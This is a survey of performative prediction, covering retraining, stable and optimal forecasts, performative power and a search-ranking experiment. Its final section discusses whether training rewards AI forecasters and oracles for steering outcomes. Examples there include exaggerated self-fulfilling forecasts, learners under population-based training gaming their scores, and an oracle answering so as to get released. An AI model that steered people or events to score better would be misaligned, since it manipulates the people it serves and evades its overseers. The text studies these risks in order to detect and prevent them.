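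Lazy deployment needs fewer releases but more data than greedy deployment. The bounds imply that greedy deployment needs roughly 100 times as many releases and results to reduce the expected squared distance from the stable model to a hundredth of its size. For the same reduction, lazy deployment needs only about 10 times as many releases but about 1,000 times as many results, if the batch size grows with the square of the number of releases.

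In simulations, greedy deployment, which releases a new model after every result, did better when the model had little influence, including in a run of the credit simulation with ε = 0.001. When ε was 100, lazy deployment, which collects more results between releases, did much better, and larger batches helped further. This makes sense because each release changes the data a lot when the influence is strong, and an update based on a single result mostly reflects noise. An organisation that suspects its forecasts have a strong effect should therefore release new models less often, even if it has enough data to update them every day. People would also have to adapt to new models less often.

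### Randomising when no single forecast is stable

No release schedule helps the traffic-jam app, because none of its possible forecasts is stable. Perdomo's 2025 randomised method, which handled the town of ten voters, works here too. If the app chooses at random between announcing 49% and 51%, the road jams on half the days. The app's squared error is about 0.26 each day, and the best fixed forecast on the same data, 50%, would have scored 0.25, so refitting the model would gain almost nothing.

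Perdomo proves that this holds more generally for yes-or-no outcomes. Before training, the forecaster chooses a set of alternative rules that predict from people's features. The method then produces forecasts that do at least nearly as well as every rule in the set on the data the forecasts cause. The theorem's limit on ε doesn't apply, and the computation is often not much harder than ordinary training.

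The method works only if forecasts affect outcomes but not features, so it wouldn't help with the simulated borrowers who close their credit lines. It may also be hard to use on people, since two identical applicants could get different scores by chance, and a lender would struggle to explain why.

### Retraining on a trial group

Organisations often try a model on a small group before using it on everybody. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what can go wrong if an organisation retrains the model between those two stages. In one example, an employment agency tests a model in Bavaria. The agency sends people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment on training courses, which help them find work. It then retrains the model on their records and wants to know how well the new version will do in the rest of Germany.

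Rodemann and colleagues derive upper limits on the model's error outside the trial. The limits rise with the share of the trial group whose data changed in response to the forecasts, and with each round of retraining. The growth over rounds can be exponential if people react strongly. In the worst case, the forecasts are self-fulfilling in the trial group and self-defeating everywhere else, so the model looks accurate in the trial and then fails when it is used outside it.

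They therefore recommend keeping the first model, which the organisation fitted before anybody reacted, and using the later data only to estimate how many people will react. This is close to the opposite of retraining until the model settles. The first model fitted to the coin has θ = 0.2 and forecasts 70% heads, but the true figure once it is in use is 74%. If the wider population reacts as the trial group did, keeping the first model preserves an error that retraining would correct.

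The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Perdomo and colleagues' lender retrains on the same population it will go on serving, whereas Rodemann and colleagues allow the wider population to react quite differently. Rodemann and colleagues also base their recommendation on which model has the best guarantee, and a retrained model with a worse guarantee can still be more accurate. An organisation that can check how people outside the trial react, for example by running a second trial elsewhere, has less reason to plan for the worst case.

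The guarantees are also loose. Rodemann and colleagues calculated one for 60,147 people in Germany who had lost their jobs in 2012. The records of 1,816 of them, or 3%, changed within 14 days. Under this guarantee, the loss on the wider population could exceed the loss on the training data by up to 0.3, and nearly all of this came from the 3%. A model that gives everybody a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 on the same scale. The calculation is only an illustration, because a real application would need records of a model's predictions for these people.

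### When the past still matters

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever model the organisation used before. This is unrealistic for lending. A borrower who defaults under a harsh model still has the default on record after the lender returns to a milder one. People also take time to notice a new model and change their behaviour.

Brown and colleagues, as Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, extend the framework by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, in which the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. A model and a distribution form a stable pair if using the model leaves the distribution unchanged and the model is the best fit to that distribution. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining still leads to a single stable pair if the loss meets the same conditions as before and the new data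 don't depend too strongly on the model or the old data.

Slow reactions alone don't change where retraining ends up, but they make it take longer to get there. Suppose that in the coin example only half the data respond to each new model, while the other half stay as they were in the previous round. Starting from the model that forecasts 70% when X = +1, retraining leads to forecasts of 72%, 73.2% and 73.9%, and still approaches 75%. Each round removes two fifths of the remaining distance instead of four fifths. An auditor who checks the forecasts soon after deployment could easily underestimate the model's influence, because the 70% forecast is at first followed by 72% heads instead of 74%.

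Lasting effects are a more serious problem. If a default under the harsh model permanently prevents a borrower from getting cheap credit, the lender may settle on a different model from the one it would have reached by starting with mild scores. The lender could not tell from its current data that the other model had been possible.

Even without lasting effects, retraining may take too long to be practical. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to a new app within hours but that borrowers may take years, and they know of no solution when an organisation has to wait for real data. In the coin example, a forecast that starts at θ = 0 takes four rounds of retraining to get within a tenth of a percentage point of the stable forecast. A lender that had to wait for three-year loans to finish before each round would need twelve years, and by then the economy would probably have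 changed how borrowers respond.

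## Minimising loss after deployment, and how that rewards steering

Retraining fits each model to the latest data without accounting for how that model will change them. An organisation can instead look for the model with the lowest loss after people have reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model, the θ that minimises PR(θ), performatively optimal. Its performative risk can't be higher than a stable model's, but its forecasts may be wrong.

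### The coin's lowest-loss forecast

In the coin example, the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Finding the best θ under squared error takes four steps.

1. The forecast misses the true probability by θ − μ − εθ in one direction or the other, so the error part of the loss is (θ − μ − εθ)².
2. The rest of the loss is the uncertainty about the coin itself, which is 1/4 − (μ + εθ)².
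3. Added together and multiplied out, these give PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².
4. If ε is below 1/2, this is a parabola that opens upwards, and its lowest point is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ and ε both 0.2, the optimum is θ = 1/3. When X = +1, this model forecasts 83.3% heads, and the coin lands heads 76.7% of the time. The stable model's forecast of 75% was exactly right, but its loss is 0.1875, compared with 0.1833 for the optimal model. The optimal model's 6.7-point error adds 0.0044 to the loss, but its forecast also makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the loss by 0.0086. The exaggeration grows with the model's influence, ε. With μ still at 0.2, as ε approaches 0.3 the lowest-loss forecast approaches 100%, although the coin then lands heads about 85% of the time.

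Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, study a similar case, in which an event's probability is a weighted average of the forecast and what the probability would otherwise have been. If the forecast has at least half the weight, announcing 0% or 100% gives the lowest expected loss. Suppose the forecast has exactly half the weight and the event would otherwise have a 55% chance. An honest forecast of 55% leaves the chance at 55% and has an expected loss of 0.2475. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 77.5% and lowers the expected loss to 0.225.

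When forecasts are self-defeating, the lowest-loss forecast is instead closer to 50% than the honest one. If ε is −0.2 in the coin example, the honest forecast is 66.7%, but announcing 64.3% scores slightly better because the coin then lands heads 67.1% of the time.

If the outcome arrives before anyone reacts to the forecast, a forecaster who cares only about that one score should be honest. Tsoy and colleagues show that this changes when later scores also count. Suppose an event would otherwise have a 75% chance in each of two rounds, the first forecast has a weight of 0.2 in determining the second-round chance, and the forecaster values the second score at 90% of the first. The best opening forecast is then 79.7%, which is slightly less accurate in the first round but raises the event's chance to 75.9% in the second.

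### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express their distinction between learning and steering as an identity. Let φ be the model now in use, and let Risk(θ, D) be the loss of model θ on data D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning lowers the first term, the new model's loss on current data. Steering makes the bracket negative by changing the data.

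Suppose the coin's stable model is in use and somebody proposes the optimal one. On the stable model's data, the optimal model has a loss of 0.1944, which is 0.0069 worse than the stable model's. Deploying it shifts the data, which lowers its loss by 0.0111, so the net gain of 0.0042 comes entirely from steering. An analyst who tested the optimal model on existing data would reject it, even though it would beat the stable model in a live test.

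The split depends on the starting model. The next table starts from θ = 0, which forecasts 50% for every toss and has a loss of 0.25.

| New model | Forecast when X = +1 | Gain from learning | Gain from steering | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First refit, θ = 0.2 | 70% | 0.0400 | 0.0160 | 0.1940 |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 0.0375 | 0.0250 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = 1/3 | 83.3% | 0.0222 | 0.0444 | 0.1833 |

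Ordinary retraining also gains from steering, even though the procedure doesn't aim at it, so such a gain is weak evidence that anyone optimised for influence. There is stronger evidence if a model's forecasts are too extreme on the data it causes and correcting them makes the loss after deployment worse.

### When retraining settles on the worst model

The coin's stable model is only slightly worse than its optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data changes too quickly. But the bound on this distance can be larger than the whole range of available models, which makes it uninformative. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case where the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all.

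In their example, deploying θ makes every outcome z equal to εθ. The loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, which is low when θ and z have the same sign and includes a charge for large θ. (The loss can be negative, and lower is still better.) Replacing z with εθ gives

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

Retraining on the data from θ gives a new model with parameter (εβ/γ)θ. In this example, β and γ are 1, ε is 0.6, θ ranges from −1 to 1, and the starting value is θ = 1.

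| Round | θ in use | Loss after deployment | Loss of the refitted model on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.100 | −0.180 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.036 | −0.065 |
| 3 | 0.36 | −0.013 | −0.023 |

In this example, retraining starts from one of the two best models and moves toward θ = 0, which is stable but has a loss of zero, the highest possible. Each refit lowers the loss on the existing data, but the loss rises once the new model is deployed. If θ could range from −10 to 10, the gap in loss between the stable model and the best one would be 10 instead of 0.1.

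In this example, retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β, which is 1. The stable model is optimal when ε is below γ/(2β), which is 0.5, and is the worst model when ε is above that. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model when ε is between 0.5 and 1.

Miller and colleagues prove that, more generally, performative risk is convex below the threshold γ/(2β), so a search that only moves downhill will reach the lowest point. The proof also requires that any model's loss on the data produced by deploying a blend of two models be no higher than its loss on the same blend of the two models' data.

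Convexity makes the optimal model easier to find, but that model's forecast can still differ from the average outcome. Suppose outcomes average 10 whatever the forecast, but their standard deviation equals the forecast. Announcing 10 is stable and right on average, with an expected squared error of 100. Announcing 5, half the true average, cuts the expected squared error to 50, the lowest possible, because the outcomes scatter less.

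### Estimating the response and optimising against it

To find an optimal model without trying every candidate on real people, an organisation has to predict how each one would change the data. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method.

For the coin, the first stage could be to deploy θ = 0 and θ = 0.4. When X = +1, the coin lands heads 70% of the time under the first model and 78% under the second. Raising the forecast by 40 points raised the chance of heads by 8 points, so ε is 0.2. The second stage is to put this estimate into the formula for PR(θ) and choose θ = 1/3, which nobody has yet deployed.

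The general version assumes that each case equals z₀ + Mθ, where z₀ is what the case would have been without the model's influence and M is an unknown matrix. The organisation deploys randomly chosen models and estimates M by regression. It then deploys θ = 0 to collect examples of z₀. Using the estimate of M and these examples, it can simulate the data that any candidate model would produce and pick the one with the lowest simulated loss.

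This needs much less data than trial-and-error methods. If the number of features is similar to the number of parameters d, getting within Δ of the lowest risk takes on the order of d/Δ cases, while trial and error takes d²/Δ². For ten parameters and a Δ of 0.01, that is 1,000 cases instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

In the credit simulation, the two-stage method settled after a few thousand cases, while a trial-and-error method was still improving after a million. Both produced more accurate models than greedy or lazy retraining when borrowers barely reacted, and the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy when they reacted strongly. This was an easy test, though, because the simulated borrowers responded exactly as the method assumes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result by Lin and Zrnic showing that a wrong assumption about the response adds an error that more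 data can't remove. The method may still do better than assumption-free searches when data are scarce.

Deploying random models on real borrowers may be unacceptable, so a lender might instead try to estimate the response from old records, treating each past score as another input when predicting default. This can work if the scores were partly random, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that the guarantees fail when the scores came from a smooth, fixed formula. If every toss with X = +1 received a 75% forecast, we can't tell from the records how much of the 75% came from X and how much from the forecast.

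The two-stage method steers outcomes by design, whereas retraining can do so by accident. It first measures how the model influences outcomes, then uses that measurement to choose a model for its effects. If the loss counts only prediction error, the method will push outcomes toward whatever is easiest to predict.

Take the borrowers who default with probability 0.08 + 0.5 × s when the lender announces s. Their expected squared error works out as 0.08 + 0.34s, which is lowest at s = 0. The lender would announce 0%, and 8% would default instead of the 16% under the stable score. Now take a riskier group whose default probability is 0.3 + 0.5 × s. Their loss is 0.3 − 0.1s, which is lowest at s = 1. If the lender announced 100% and still lent to them, 80% would default, compared with 60% under the stable score. The same method halves defaults in one group and raises them by a third in the other,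 and in neither case has anybody considered what default does to the borrowers. (A real response is unlikely to stay in a straight line all the way to 100%.)

### Performative power

How much an organisation can gain by steering depends on its performative power. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this formally as

P = the largest value, over the actions f open to the firm, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

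Here z(u) describes person u's present behaviour or outcome, and z_f(u) describes what it would be if the firm took action f. How much of this power a firm has depends on the outcome, the set of actions and the measure of distance that an investigator chooses. Suppose the outcome is the probability of default, and the lender currently gives its safer borrowers a score of 16%. If the lender can move the score by at most five points, its power is 2.5 percentage points. If it can announce any score, its power is 42 percentage points, because a score of 100% would raise default from 16% to 58%.

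Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to current data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where L is how fast the loss can change as the data change. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, anticipating the response can lower the loss by at most 0.04. A firm with little power therefore gains little by trying to steer, much as a small farm gains little by trying to change the market price of wheat. High power makes a large gain possible but doesn't guarantee one.

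Outside options reduce the firm's power. In their model, applicants change their features to qualify for a service, but nobody spends more on this than the service is worth to them beyond the next best option. Someone who values a loan at 500 dollars more than any alternative will spend up to 500 dollars on looking creditworthy, but nothing if another lender offers an equally good loan. Personalised decisions increase the firm's power because it can demand as much from each applicant as that applicant would bear, whereas a single cut-off mainly affects people near it.

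Competition can reduce a firm's power over applicants to zero, even with only two firms. Applicants choose the firm with the easier requirement, so each firm lowers its own until lowering it further would lose money. Neither can then demand more, because its applicants would leave. This result assumes that the two services are identical and that applicants can compare them and switch freely. Borrowers with poor credit records often can't, so counting the lenders in a city is a poor way to measure how much power each lender has.

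Hardt and colleagues also consider many firms that share a population equally and use the same loss. If we apply their model to the coin, a single forecaster predicts 83.3% heads, two each predict 78.6%, and ten each predict 75.6%. As more forecasters are added, the forecast approaches the stable 75%. If they collude, it returns to 83.3%. Competition thus removes the exaggeration but not the forecasters' combined influence, since the coin would land heads only 70% of the time without them.

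### Moving search results to see who clicks

A search ranking is in effect a prediction of which results people will want, and people tend to click on whatever is at the top. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect without help from the search companies. (They borrowed the title from MacKenzie's book on financial models.)

The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged pages of Google and Bing results before the user saw them. For each new search, it picked an arrangement at random. On Google, it either left the page alone or made one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. The change took about 40 milliseconds, and people who tried an early version gave no sign of noticing. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

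Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks. The researchers dropped clicks on pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results, and clicks from each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently just after joining. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

When Google's first result moved down one place, its share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. The table gives this fall and others as a proportion of the clicks the result would have had if it had not moved.

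| Change to the page | Fall in clicks on Google's first result |
|---|---|
| Move it down one place | 44% |
| Move it down two places | More than 50% |
| Add a shopping box | 23% |
| Add advertisements and a shopping box | 44% |
| Add both and move it down one place | 66% |

The last three figures come from the 3.2% of cases in which Google would normally have shown a shopping box, and the researchers worked them out by hiding existing content.

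Whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. Each ranking therefore looked roughly correct when judged by the clicks it produced, so all of them were close to performatively stable. But Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there, so the ranking reflects what people want as well as influencing what they choose.

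The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had emailed, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. The study included only about 600 Bing searches and measured clicks, not whether people found what they needed. Still, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places. Because the extension made only small changes, the results put a lower limit on Google's power over clicks. They don't show whether Google uses that power to make clicks more predictable.

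The Commission's interest came from its case against Google, which it fined 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt sketch how an investigator could use their figures in such a case. Suppose 80% of a rival site's visits come from Google, 70% of those come while the site is among the top two results, and rearranging the page removes an average of 53% of that 70%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic. The 70% is an assumption and the 53% rests partly on one, so the calculation illustrates the method more than it supports a finding about Google.

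### Choosing what to aim for

Stability is the better aim when people read a forecast as information and make their own decisions. A family deciding whether to continue life support needs to know the actual chance of recovery, and a performatively optimal forecast could be wrong by design. Stability is also easier to check, because an organisation can certify that a model is optimal only if it knows how people would react to models it has never deployed. An organisation with little performative power also gives up little by not steering.

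But reaching a stable model may take several rounds, and stopping early can be worse than minimising loss after deployment. Tsoy and colleagues compare the optimal forecast with one that repeats the last observed rate. Suppose an event has been happening 75% of the time, and the first public forecast has a self-defeating effect with a weight of 0.2. Announcing 75% lowers the rate to 65%, so the forecast is wrong by ten points. The lowest-loss forecast is 64.3%, and the event then happens 67.1% of the time. Only a forecast of 66.7% would be exactly right. A forecaster who gets one attempt has to anticipate the response to find it.

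Optimality is a sensible goal when people value predictability for its own sake. For example, a parcel company's customers benefit if its delivery estimates become more accurate because drivers work to meet them. The company can also test different estimates with little harm to anyone, but few lenders or hospitals are in that position.

Stability and optimality are often both inadequate aims, because the loss leaves out what people care about. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the average outcome equals the model's forecast, and outcomes vary more when the forecast is higher. Every model is then stable, and the one with the lowest loss forecasts zero for everyone. If the outcomes were exam marks, stability would give no reason to prefer high marks to low ones, and the optimal model would lead the class to score zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a related problem from work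 by Jagadeesan and colleagues. If a firm calculates its optimal rule by assuming that applicants respond with perfect rationality, the rule burdens them more than the rules it would get from a wide range of other assumptions.

The organisation can instead add the missing concern to the loss. Perdomo notes that a loss may depend on the outcome itself as well as on the forecast's accuracy, and Miller and colleagues suggest that a lender could penalise a high average default rate. If each default among the riskier borrowers adds 0.25 to the loss, the total loss is 0.4 for announcing 100% and 0.375 for announcing 0%. The optimal forecast therefore moves from 100% to 0%, and 30% of these borrowers default instead of 80%.

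The penalty would have no effect on retraining, which treats the defaults in the latest data as fixed. Every candidate model gets the same penalty, so the lender still ends up announcing 60%. To benefit from the penalty, the lender has to anticipate how the borrower will respond to the forecast, which is difficult to estimate. The penalty also has to be large enough. At 0.15 per default, announcing 100% would still have the lowest loss, so somebody has to decide how bad a default is, and the lender and the borrower may disagree.

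The penalty also leaves the lender with a false forecast, because 30% of the borrowers it scores at 0% will default. The lender would do better to treat the interest rate as a decision, compare the expected defaults and profits at each rate, choose one, and then forecast honestly for that rate.

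## Checking whether training gives an AI predictor a reason to steer

A lender steers on purpose if it estimates how borrowers will respond to its scores and then announces whichever score has the lowest loss. An AI predictor might steer without anyone intending it if its training favours answers that come true because people act on them. To check for this, an auditor has to examine how the developer trained the system and chose it over other versions, as well as its accuracy.

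### The oracle worry

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even an oracle with no other connection to the outside world affects it through its answers. In one of their examples, an oracle predicts a company's profit, and investors and customers respond. The company then earns 70% of what it would have earned without a prediction, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If it would have earned 6 and the oracle predicts 6, it earns 7.8. The only prediction that comes true is 10.5, so an accurate oracle raises the profit by 75%.

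That oracle has no choice to make, because only one prediction is correct. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider questions with several self-fulfilling answers, where even a system that only predicts would in effect choose which one comes true. They also warn that a system aiming for long-term accuracy might achieve it by making the world more predictable. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, because the oracle is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it."

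As an argument, the worry has four premises:

1. Developers select the system for accuracy.
2. Its answers affect the events that determine its score.
3. It can model this effect well enough to tell which answers will score better.
4. Selection reaches the effect. When an answer scores well because it changed the event, training makes similar answers more likely.

If all four hold, the system will tend to give answers that make events easier to predict, whether or not those events are good for anyone. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes think this could be disastrous if the system is very capable, since life is chaotic and the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or have lost control.

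The first premise is true of nearly every forecaster, and whether the second is true depends on who listens to the forecasts. The third becomes more plausible as models improve, because a model trained on text about bank runs has the information that forecasts can start them. The fourth is disputed. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle maximises reward and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which earns the highest reward. That assumption is sensible for designing safeguards, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether a particular system has such an incentive.

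### Training on questions that have already resolved

The main objection is that ordinary training doesn't satisfy the fourth premise. A developer can train a forecaster on questions about past events, which its answers can't change.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster this way on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. They gave a language model web search and other tools, and filtered out anything published after each question's cut-off date, 7 to 90 days before the question resolved. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward was 1 minus the forecast's squared error.

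Suppose one of those questions was whether the Last National Bank would fail, and the bank did fail. A forecast of 100% earns a reward of 1, and a forecast of 50% earns 0.75. A forecast of 0% earns nothing in training because the bank has already closed. On a live question, the same forecast could have reassured depositors, prevented the failure, and earned the full reward.

Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar separation in their proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain data without pursuing goals. Its training would use a fixed set of data and change only the model's parameters, so nothing it did in the outside world could improve its training score. They also want every question to have a single correct answer, because a system that could choose between equally correct answers could use that choice to influence events.

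The objection is good, and it applies to several forecasters that researchers have trained. But training on resolved questions doesn't penalise influence either, and it is only one part of producing a working forecaster.

### Four routes around the objection

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence without anyone deliberately training it to. Hudson cites earlier work for three of them but not for the fourth, training without gradients. Hudson also doesn't test any of the four separately, since the paper's experiments concern a remedy, making predictors compete for accuracy.

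One way a system might steer is to consider several possible forecasts, estimate how well each would score if announced, and choose the best. For the bank with three correct forecasts, it would announce 0% or 100%, since both score better than 50%. It could do this even if training had never rewarded influence. A developer can easily check the program's code for such a search, but a neural network might also learn to do something similar internally, which would be much harder to detect.

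Current forecasters search for evidence. The model that Afifi and colleagues trained carries a provisional probability from one web search to the next. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) sample several predictions and use the median. Neither procedure chooses an answer based on the score it is likely to get, so this route remains a theoretical possibility.

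Selection between models can also reward steering, even if the training of each model ignores influence. In the coin example, a forecast of 75% is correct but a forecast of 83.3% has the lowest loss. If a developer tries an accurate model and an exaggerating one on 500 live tosses each and keeps whichever has the lower loss, the exaggerating model will be kept about 60% of the time. This pressure is weak in a single comparison, but it can add up over many. Hudson mentions that competition between firms could have the same effect. Selection between models also has the best experimental evidence, described below.

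A predictor could also start to steer after deployment because of how it generalises. Rubi and Johannes explain that historical data contain no cases in which the model's own forecast affected the outcome, so several rules fit the data equally well: predict what would happen if nobody heard the forecast, predict what will happen once people hear it, or give whichever answer will score best. These rules produce different forecasts only once people start listening to the model. Rubi and Johannes find it at least plausible that training usually produces a system that treats each forecast in isolation, but they doubt that it will produce one that ignores its own influence altogether.

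The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the harmful rule. A predictor could know that a forecast can start a bank run without using that knowledge to get a better score. For it to do so, training would have to produce something like a general aim of scoring well, and that aim would have to persist in situations where influencing the outcome improves the score.

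The last route is a training method that doesn't use gradients. Most current models learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. This calculation normally treats the outcome as fixed, so it doesn't reward a forecast for changing the outcome. Hudson warns that developers might one day build powerful models by some other method. The closest evidence is a small experiment in which a method that learns from running averages sometimes exploited its influence on the outcome.

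### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

That experiment comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that the algorithm itself causes. The paper is early and its learners are tiny, but it provides a clear way to test whether a training method rewards steering.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three properties of an incentive:

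- It is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is revealed if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

For example, a news site can predict clicks more accurately if its least predictable readers leave, so there is an incentive to drive them away. This incentive is hidden from an algorithm that gets no data on how its recommendations affect who comes back. Comparing several algorithms after weeks of use and keeping the most accurate can reveal the incentive. Even then, an algorithm may not pursue it, because learning which articles drive away which readers may be too hard.

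An auditor who sees no steering can't conclude that training hides the incentive from the model, because the model may be too weak or undertrained to find it. Krueger and colleagues addressed this by making their tests so simple that a model should find any incentive its training reveals.

### The two-target test

In the test for prediction, the learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first also has a fixed variance, unless the learner predicted above 0.5 for the second number in the previous round, in which case the first number is exactly zero.

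The learner can therefore make one prediction worse to make the other easy. If the first number also normally has a variance of 1, the expected squared errors are as follows.

| Prediction for the second number, every round | Error on the first number | Error on the second number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just above 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Ordinary gradient descent passes this test. In any given round, moving the second prediction towards zero lowers the expected loss. There is still an incentive to steer, but it is hidden because the benefit of a high prediction arrives one round later, when the calculation treats it as a fixed feature of the data.

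Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the parameters. It works like this:

1. Train many learners in parallel by ordinary gradient descent.
2. After a set number of rounds, called the interval, compare their performance in the last round.
3. Replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.
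4. Make small random changes to the learners' settings and continue.

The loss stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed the test. If a learner's second prediction happens to rise above 0.5, it gets a lower loss in the next round, so the method is more likely to copy it. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner, and with shorter intervals, which make selection more frequent.

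Each learner in this test consists of two adjustable numbers and can't model its effect on anything, yet the population ends up steering. The third premise of the oracle worry is therefore unnecessary when developers select models by their results, because selection can find the effect by trial and error.

### Short-sighted learners that plan ahead

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

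| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point but lowers the next round's by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to count only the current reward, so a learner that works as intended should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because the learner gives up reward now to improve the conditions it will face later. A forecaster does the same if it makes a worse prediction today to make tomorrow's events more predictable.

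Ordinary short-sighted learners defected, but large populations under population-based training often cooperated, even when the interval was a single round. A learner that starts defecting gains half a point once, then loses half a point in every later round because of its own earlier defections. Learners that keep cooperating score zero, so the copying step favours them. When the researchers replaced population-based training with a different outer method, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one round.

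Q-learning failed even without selection between learners. This method keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. In three of five runs, a Q-learner that was supposed to count only the current reward cooperated 80–90% of the time. Whenever it switched to defecting, it gained in the first round and lost in the following ones, so the average for defecting fell and the learner went back to cooperating. The averages mixed the effect of the current move with that of the previous one.

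This failure was less common than the five runs suggest. Of all 30 runs, 10 failed, all from a starting point that the researchers had set by hand. The researchers gave the learner an invented memory of losing half a point by defecting, and made its previous move a cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect. The result is still a useful warning to developers who might assume that setting a system to ignore future rewards is enough to stop it pursuing them.

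### Context swapping and the simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved every learner to a different copy after each round. If a learner made a bad prediction that improved the next round, the improvement then raised the score of the learner that arrived next instead of its own.

In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, and Q-learning no longer settled on cooperation in any run. It worked less well for small populations with very short intervals. Ten learners with an interval of one round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

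The researchers then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each round, a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. The simulation assumes that the top article always makes the user more interested in its topic, and that users' loyalty to the site changes in proportion to how much the top article interests them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

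Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that selected for accuracy among 20 recommenders every ten rounds. The selected recommenders became accurate sooner, but their users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Within a few hundred rounds, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

More accurate recommenders might have more effect on people, so the researchers also compared the two methods at the same level of accuracy. The selected recommenders caused more change than the ordinary ones only above 60% accuracy, and at low accuracy they caused less. If real systems behave similarly, an auditor who tests an early, weak version could miss the problem. But the comparison pools results from every stage of training, and accuracy partly depends on how uniform the audience has already become, so the comparison can't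 cleanly separate selection for influence from faster learning.

The results also held only if the user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests. The researchers built both kinds of change into the simulation, so it does not estimate how much recommenders change real people.

Context swapping had little effect here on the changes in users when the researchers selected between recommenders, and it mostly slowed learning when they didn't. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable for this environment because the copies drift apart, so a recommender that suits the users in one copy may do badly in the next. Context swapping isn't possible at all for forecasts of a national election or the stock market, because there is only one copy of each. A firm could rotate its models between cities, but only if a forecast in one city doesn't affect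 events in another.

### Recommenders and chatbots in use

Studies of working systems mostly test whether the systems influence people, and much less often whether training selected them for doing so. The browser-extension experiment, for example, found that the order of Google's results affects what people click. A ranking chosen by hand by Google's staff would presumably have a similar effect, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether training selected for this influence.

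Studies of recommenders and preferences have the same limitation. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which the range of items a recommender offered narrowed over time, and an experiment in which seeing a false news story once made people more likely to believe it. Together these findings make it plausible that recommenders change what people want to read, but neither is evidence that a recommender's training favoured such changes. The changes may happen as a side effect even if developers succeed in hiding the incentive.

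A site could test for selection by choosing two recommenders from a set of candidates with the same design. It would choose one for how well it predicts old clicks and the other for how well it predicts clicks over several months of live use, then randomly assign new users to one or the other. If the recommender chosen on live results changed people's interests more, even though both predicted old clicks equally well, the extra change would probably come from selection.

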